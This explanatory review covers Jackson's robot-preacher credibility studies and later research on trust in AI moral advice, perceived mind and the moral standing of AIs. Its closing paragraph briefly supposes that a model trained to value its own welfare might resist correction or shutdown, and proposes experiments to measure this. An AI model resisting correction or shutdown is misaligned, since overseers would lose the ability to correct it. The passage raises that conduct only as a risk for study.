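Jackson extended the argument well beyond religion in *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, an opinion article in Scientific American. It argues that some jobs depend on credibility as well as the capabilities that automation forecasts usually consider, and that machines in those jobs will suffer a "credibility penalty". For example, students need teachers who care about what they teach, and the Gettysburg Address would have been less powerful from a robot. The article recommends giving AI tools to human workers in such jobs instead of replacing them.

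Teaching and political leadership plausibly depend on sincerity as preaching does, though the three studies tested only preachers. Health care and self-driving vehicles fit less well. The article also finds a credibility penalty in these fields, but the supplement attributes reluctance there mainly to mistakes about capability. Patients overestimate how well a human doctor understands their particular case, and drivers overestimate their own safety. The article can include both fields because it defines credibility broadly, as whether people trust someone to do something, rather than as living by one's beliefs. Mistakes about capability, which better information might correct, would be easier to fix than a lack of perceived belief.

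Jackson was more cautious in interviews. He told Cosmos that he "wouldn't be so sure" religious leaders would ever be fully automated, and told ZME Science that robots "may struggle" in jobs that need high credibility. He added that the results might not apply outside Japan, Singapore and the United States. He also said many people seemed to think robots could be effective preachers. That fits the small gap at Kodaiji better than the article's claim that some jobs will never go to robots.

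### Since ChatGPT

The researchers ran Study 3 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had read fluent text written by an AI. OpenAI now reports more than 70 million requests about religion each week, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026). *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) describes AI teachers with large audiences.

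Later research has studied the subject in other ways but has not repeated the three studies. In *AI in the House of God*, Perera and Athukorala (2025) analysed thousands of comments on YouTube videos of AI-led worship, including services in Germany and Texas. These commenters chose to watch and respond, so their comments cannot show how an AI sermon changes a congregation's commitment.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This correlation does not contradict the 2023 results, because a believer can consult a chatbot without wanting it to lead a service. A case mentioned in the paper illustrates the difference. In 2024, an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

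Survey answers are similarly divided. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 34% of practising Christians in the United States consider spiritual advice from AI as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagree. Yet 72% are concerned about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. People may still want a preacher to be a role model, even if they don't need one for advice they ask for in private.

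## What later studies say about trust and moral standing (2024 to 2026)

Jackson has left open whether people will come to accept machines as moral guides. In a 2024 article on the automation research, Chicago Booth reported that the researchers think people's reluctance to trust AI with moral decisions may fade. Jackson does not seem to have said more on the subject since.

Jackson does not seem to have studied whether people grant AI moral standing. Other researchers have linked the preacher experiments to that question, and many of them use the same framework of agency and experience. Jackson's profile at the University of Chicago mentions research on how social media algorithms may contribute to polarisation and false beliefs, but that work concerns software that selects posts, not machines that people might credit with a mind. The Deepest Beliefs Lab lists papers on AI from 2024 and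 2025, including a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam, Waytz and others, but Jackson is not an author of any of them.

### Trust in a game

In the 2023 sermon study, ratings of agency and experience rose and fell together, so Jackson and colleagues could not tell which of the two a preacher needs. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues separated them using two economic games in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024). In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. In a trust game, a player sends money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. People played each game only once, with a bot, so neither side could build a reputation.

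The researchers first varied the bot's picture from extremely machine-like to extremely humanlike. A more humanlike picture could change several impressions at once, so in another experiment they described the bot's agency and experience in words. They concluded that perceived experience makes people more generous towards a bot, while perceived agency makes them more willing to trust it. They call this the "specificity of mind" hypothesis.

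If they are right, a machine that seems able to plan but not to feel could still be a trusted partner. That would limit Jackson's argument that a preacher needs both capacities. But a player who sends money only has to predict that the partner will return some of it, while a worshipper has to believe that the preacher is sincere. Researchers could compare the two kinds of trust by applying Oudah's descriptions to the author of Jackson's sermon. Gray also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the framework would be useful.

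Trust may also depend on whether a robot expresses moral values. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can cooperate or cheat, put more trust in robots that expressed moral values than in robots that expressed emotions. Preachers offer something closer to moral values than to planning or feeling.

### Advice and example

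*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, a 2025 paper from Gray's group on the Deepest Beliefs Lab list, seems the hardest to reconcile with the preacher studies. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared moral advice from a language model with an expert ethicist's, and found that the model rivalled the ethicist in perceived expertise. In the preacher studies, however, crediting a sermon to an AI made its author seem much less credible. It is unclear why people would rate a machine's moral advice so highly if they think it has little or no mind.

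A partial explanation is that expertise differs from credibility. Jackson's credibility questions asked whether the preacher was a good role model and believed the message. A doctor who smokes can give sound advice about smoking and still be a poor example to patients. Advice also usually comes with reasons that people can weigh for themselves. A sermon may ask them to commit to something they cannot check. According to the theory behind Jackson's studies, people then look for evidence that the speaker believes it.

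The comparisons also differ in what they hold constant. Everyone in Jackson's study read the same sermon, so only the name of the author could affect their ratings, but a language model and an ethicist write different advice. Both results could be true, because people might prefer the model's wording even if they would trust the same advice more from a human.

Zheng and colleagues offer another reason why believers might accept advice from a machine. As long as the source is reliable, someone who thinks moral truths are objective may care less about who conveys them than someone who thinks morality depends on relationships and context. If moral truths are objective, a member of the clergy, a sacred text and a chatbot could all pass on the same one.

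But this was only one of several explanations they tested, and not the one they found most important. They surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 in September, and looked for variables that could account for the link between being religious and asking chatbots for moral advice. The main one was a general habit of seeking moral advice. Religious people also tended to consult 13 other kinds of source more often, none of them AI or explicitly religious. Consulting many sources in this way is different from taking one of them as a role model. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for a smaller part of the link. Both results are correlational, and people may come to see a chatbot as an authority because they already use it.

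The line between advice and example may not be sharp. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* draws on theories of mind perception to argue that people attribute moral capabilities to an AI only to the extent that it seems to have intentions and make independent decisions. Emotional language, personal viewpoints and a confident tone can give that impression. If this argument is right, an adviser needs a perceived mind too, and chatbots may do well because conversation makes them seem to have more of a mind than a robot reciting scripture. Ladak and colleagues cite a study that partly supports this, in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts.

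The difference between advice and example still seems the better explanation, because people generally attribute very little feeling to chatbots. A direct test would be to give all participants the same advice, credit it to either an AI or an ethicist, and ask them whether the advice is good and whether its author is someone to imitate. Jackson's theory predicts that the AI label would lower the second rating more than the first.

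### Moral standing across 26 entities

Ladak and colleagues surveyed 975 people in the United States, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, to find out whether people care what happens to AIs. Each person rated 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AIs and 12 other things, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The AIs included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the humanoid robot Sophia and Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

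The researchers measured moral standing and moral agency with two questions each, on a scale from 0 to 100. For moral standing, which the paper calls moral patiency, they asked how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. For moral agency, they asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and whether it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.

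| Average rating | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.01 | Jennie (robot puppy), 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.64 | Roomba (robot vacuum), 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.33 | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.58 | 94.28 |
| Moral standing | Rock, 11.74 | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | 95.39 |

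People ranked every AI below an ant in moral standing. Intelligence did little to raise an AI's standing. People gave the AI Cicero and a toddler statistically indistinguishable ratings for agency, but thought the toddler deserved far more moral concern. They also saw no more experience in ChatGPT than in a rock or a hard drive.

Among the AIs, perceived experience predicted moral standing more than twice as strongly as perceived agency, which fits the framework. The results for blame fit it less well. Agency and experience predicted the moral agency of AIs about equally, whereas in the 2007 survey, judgements about punishment followed agency and had little to do with experience. So the distinction between agency and experience is more useful for explaining which machines people want to protect than which ones they hold responsible.

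Perceived experience doesn't fully explain moral standing. People saw slightly more experience in Jennie than in a river, yet gave the river much more moral standing, perhaps because people and animals depend on it. The self-driving car also ranked above ChatGPT in moral standing, although the two did not differ significantly in perceived experience. Some people who said it would be wrong to harm the car may have been thinking of its owner or of passengers who could be hurt. The researchers averaged these answers with answers to a question about moral concern, which is less open to that reading.

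### Describing an AI as able to feel

Ladak's participants rated mind and morality on the same page, so their answers may partly reflect a general impression of each entity. Pauketat, Shank, Manoli and Anthis provide better evidence about cause in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people in total, in which they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

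These concepts are close to agency and experience, but Pauketat and colleagues preferred sentience because hunger, the clearest marker of experience in the 2007 survey, combines a bodily need, a sensation and an emotion. These go together in animals because of how animals evolved, but an AI might have something like distress without anything like an empty stomach, and a survey that asks about hunger would miss that distress.

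Describing the AI as sentient raised perceived mind and moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, and the moral consideration extended to AI in general. This is the strongest evidence that telling people a machine can feel leads them to grant it more moral standing. But describing the AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. Some of the effect of the sentience description may therefore have come from the autonomy people inferred.

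Autonomy raised the perceived threat from AI more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent across the experiments. Gray and Wegner had found that a computer with feelings bothered people far more than one that could plan, but they asked how uneasy a particular machine made people feel, whereas Pauketat and colleagues asked about the threat from AI in general. A person could find a computer with feelings creepier than a program that acts alone and still think the program is more dangerous.

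*Uncanny Valley in Conversation* follows Gray and Wegner in attributing that unease to people's expectation that machines cannot feel. This is a problem for designers because signs of feeling that make people kinder to a machine could also make them more uncomfortable around it.

In these experiments, the researchers told participants whether the AI could feel. Outside an experiment, people have to decide this for themselves, and many will not believe a company that says its chatbot can feel. The results therefore show how people respond to the idea of a sentient AI, which may differ from how they would treat a real product.

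### Whether people see more mind in AI than before

Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% of people thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought that at least some existing AI was. A single survey can't show whether perceived mind has risen as chatbots have become more fluent.

Comparing studies from different years doesn't clearly show a change in public opinion either. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below adults. Ladak and colleagues had found that people saw less agency in ChatGPT than in an ant. The results may differ because Ladak's questions about agency concerned planning and self-control, and a person may think that ChatGPT reasons well but has no goals of its own. The studies agree more closely on experience, for which Stone's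 participants rated ChatGPT below everything except robots.

*Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a University of British Columbia thesis based on eleven experiments from 2020 to 2024, concludes by contrast that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI, and that doing so affects how they see human minds, including their own. This is compatible with low average ratings, because the average will be low if most people rate a chatbot's feelings at zero, even if many others rate them highly.

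How companies and journalists describe AI might also change these ratings, but the evidence is mixed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used videos to present the models, and its main results were replicated in a follow-up with 604 people. Stone varied whether a news story described language models in human or computational terms and found no effect. A video that presents a chatbot as a companion may influence people more than a metaphor in a news story does.

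Repeated surveys would be the best way to measure change. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on one candidate, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, collected another wave in 2025. Pauketat and colleagues report from nationally representative US data that the share of adults who thought AI might harm them, other Americans or future generations grew between 2021 and 2023. This does not show that perceived mind rose too, because people can fear a machine more without seeing more mind in it.

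### Perceived standing and actual standing

The features that raise an AI's perceived moral standing may be unrelated to what it is owed. Jennie, whose description mentioned realistic movements, facial expressions and vocalisations, ranked highest in moral standing among the AIs. Those features make a robot seem able to feel, but they are not good evidence that it can. An AI that could suffer but had no face or voice might rank near the bottom. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* therefore recommends treating "Is this AI system sentient?" and "How do humans psychologically experience this system?" as separate questions that need separate evidence.

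Perceived standing can still affect what governments and companies do, because public opinion influences both. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey about 11 possible rights for AI, in which most people weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support any of the others. They also warn that if people mistakenly saw a self-driving car or chatbot as being as responsible as a corporation, its developers might escape blame for the harm it causes. So far, people hold even the self-driving car much less responsible than a corporation.

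People who attribute a mind to an AI do not necessarily want different policies for it, though. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous had no effect on the policies people preferred, and describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects. People may agree that a sentient machine deserves consideration without agreeing on what the law should be.

People in the AI industry also disagree about whether AIs have interests to protect. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

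Without settling that question, a company could, for example, forbid users to be needlessly cruel to its models. If there is even a small chance that the models can suffer, such a rule could prevent a serious wrong without burdening users much, since it stops only needless cruelty. This reasoning is much weaker for more demanding measures, such as giving up useful research. It also requires the chance to be more than negligible, and that chance cannot be estimated from public ratings of ChatGPT's feelings. According to Pauketat and colleagues, experts agree that no current AI is sentient, though most think sentient AI is possible.

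Protecting AI could also be risky, even if AI could suffer. A model trained to give weight to its own interests might resist correction or shutdown. This is a serious concern about training, but it applies less directly to a rule about how users behave, which a company could enforce without teaching its models anything about their welfare. Researchers could measure this risk by training otherwise similar models with and without statements that their welfare matters, then comparing how readily they accept correction.
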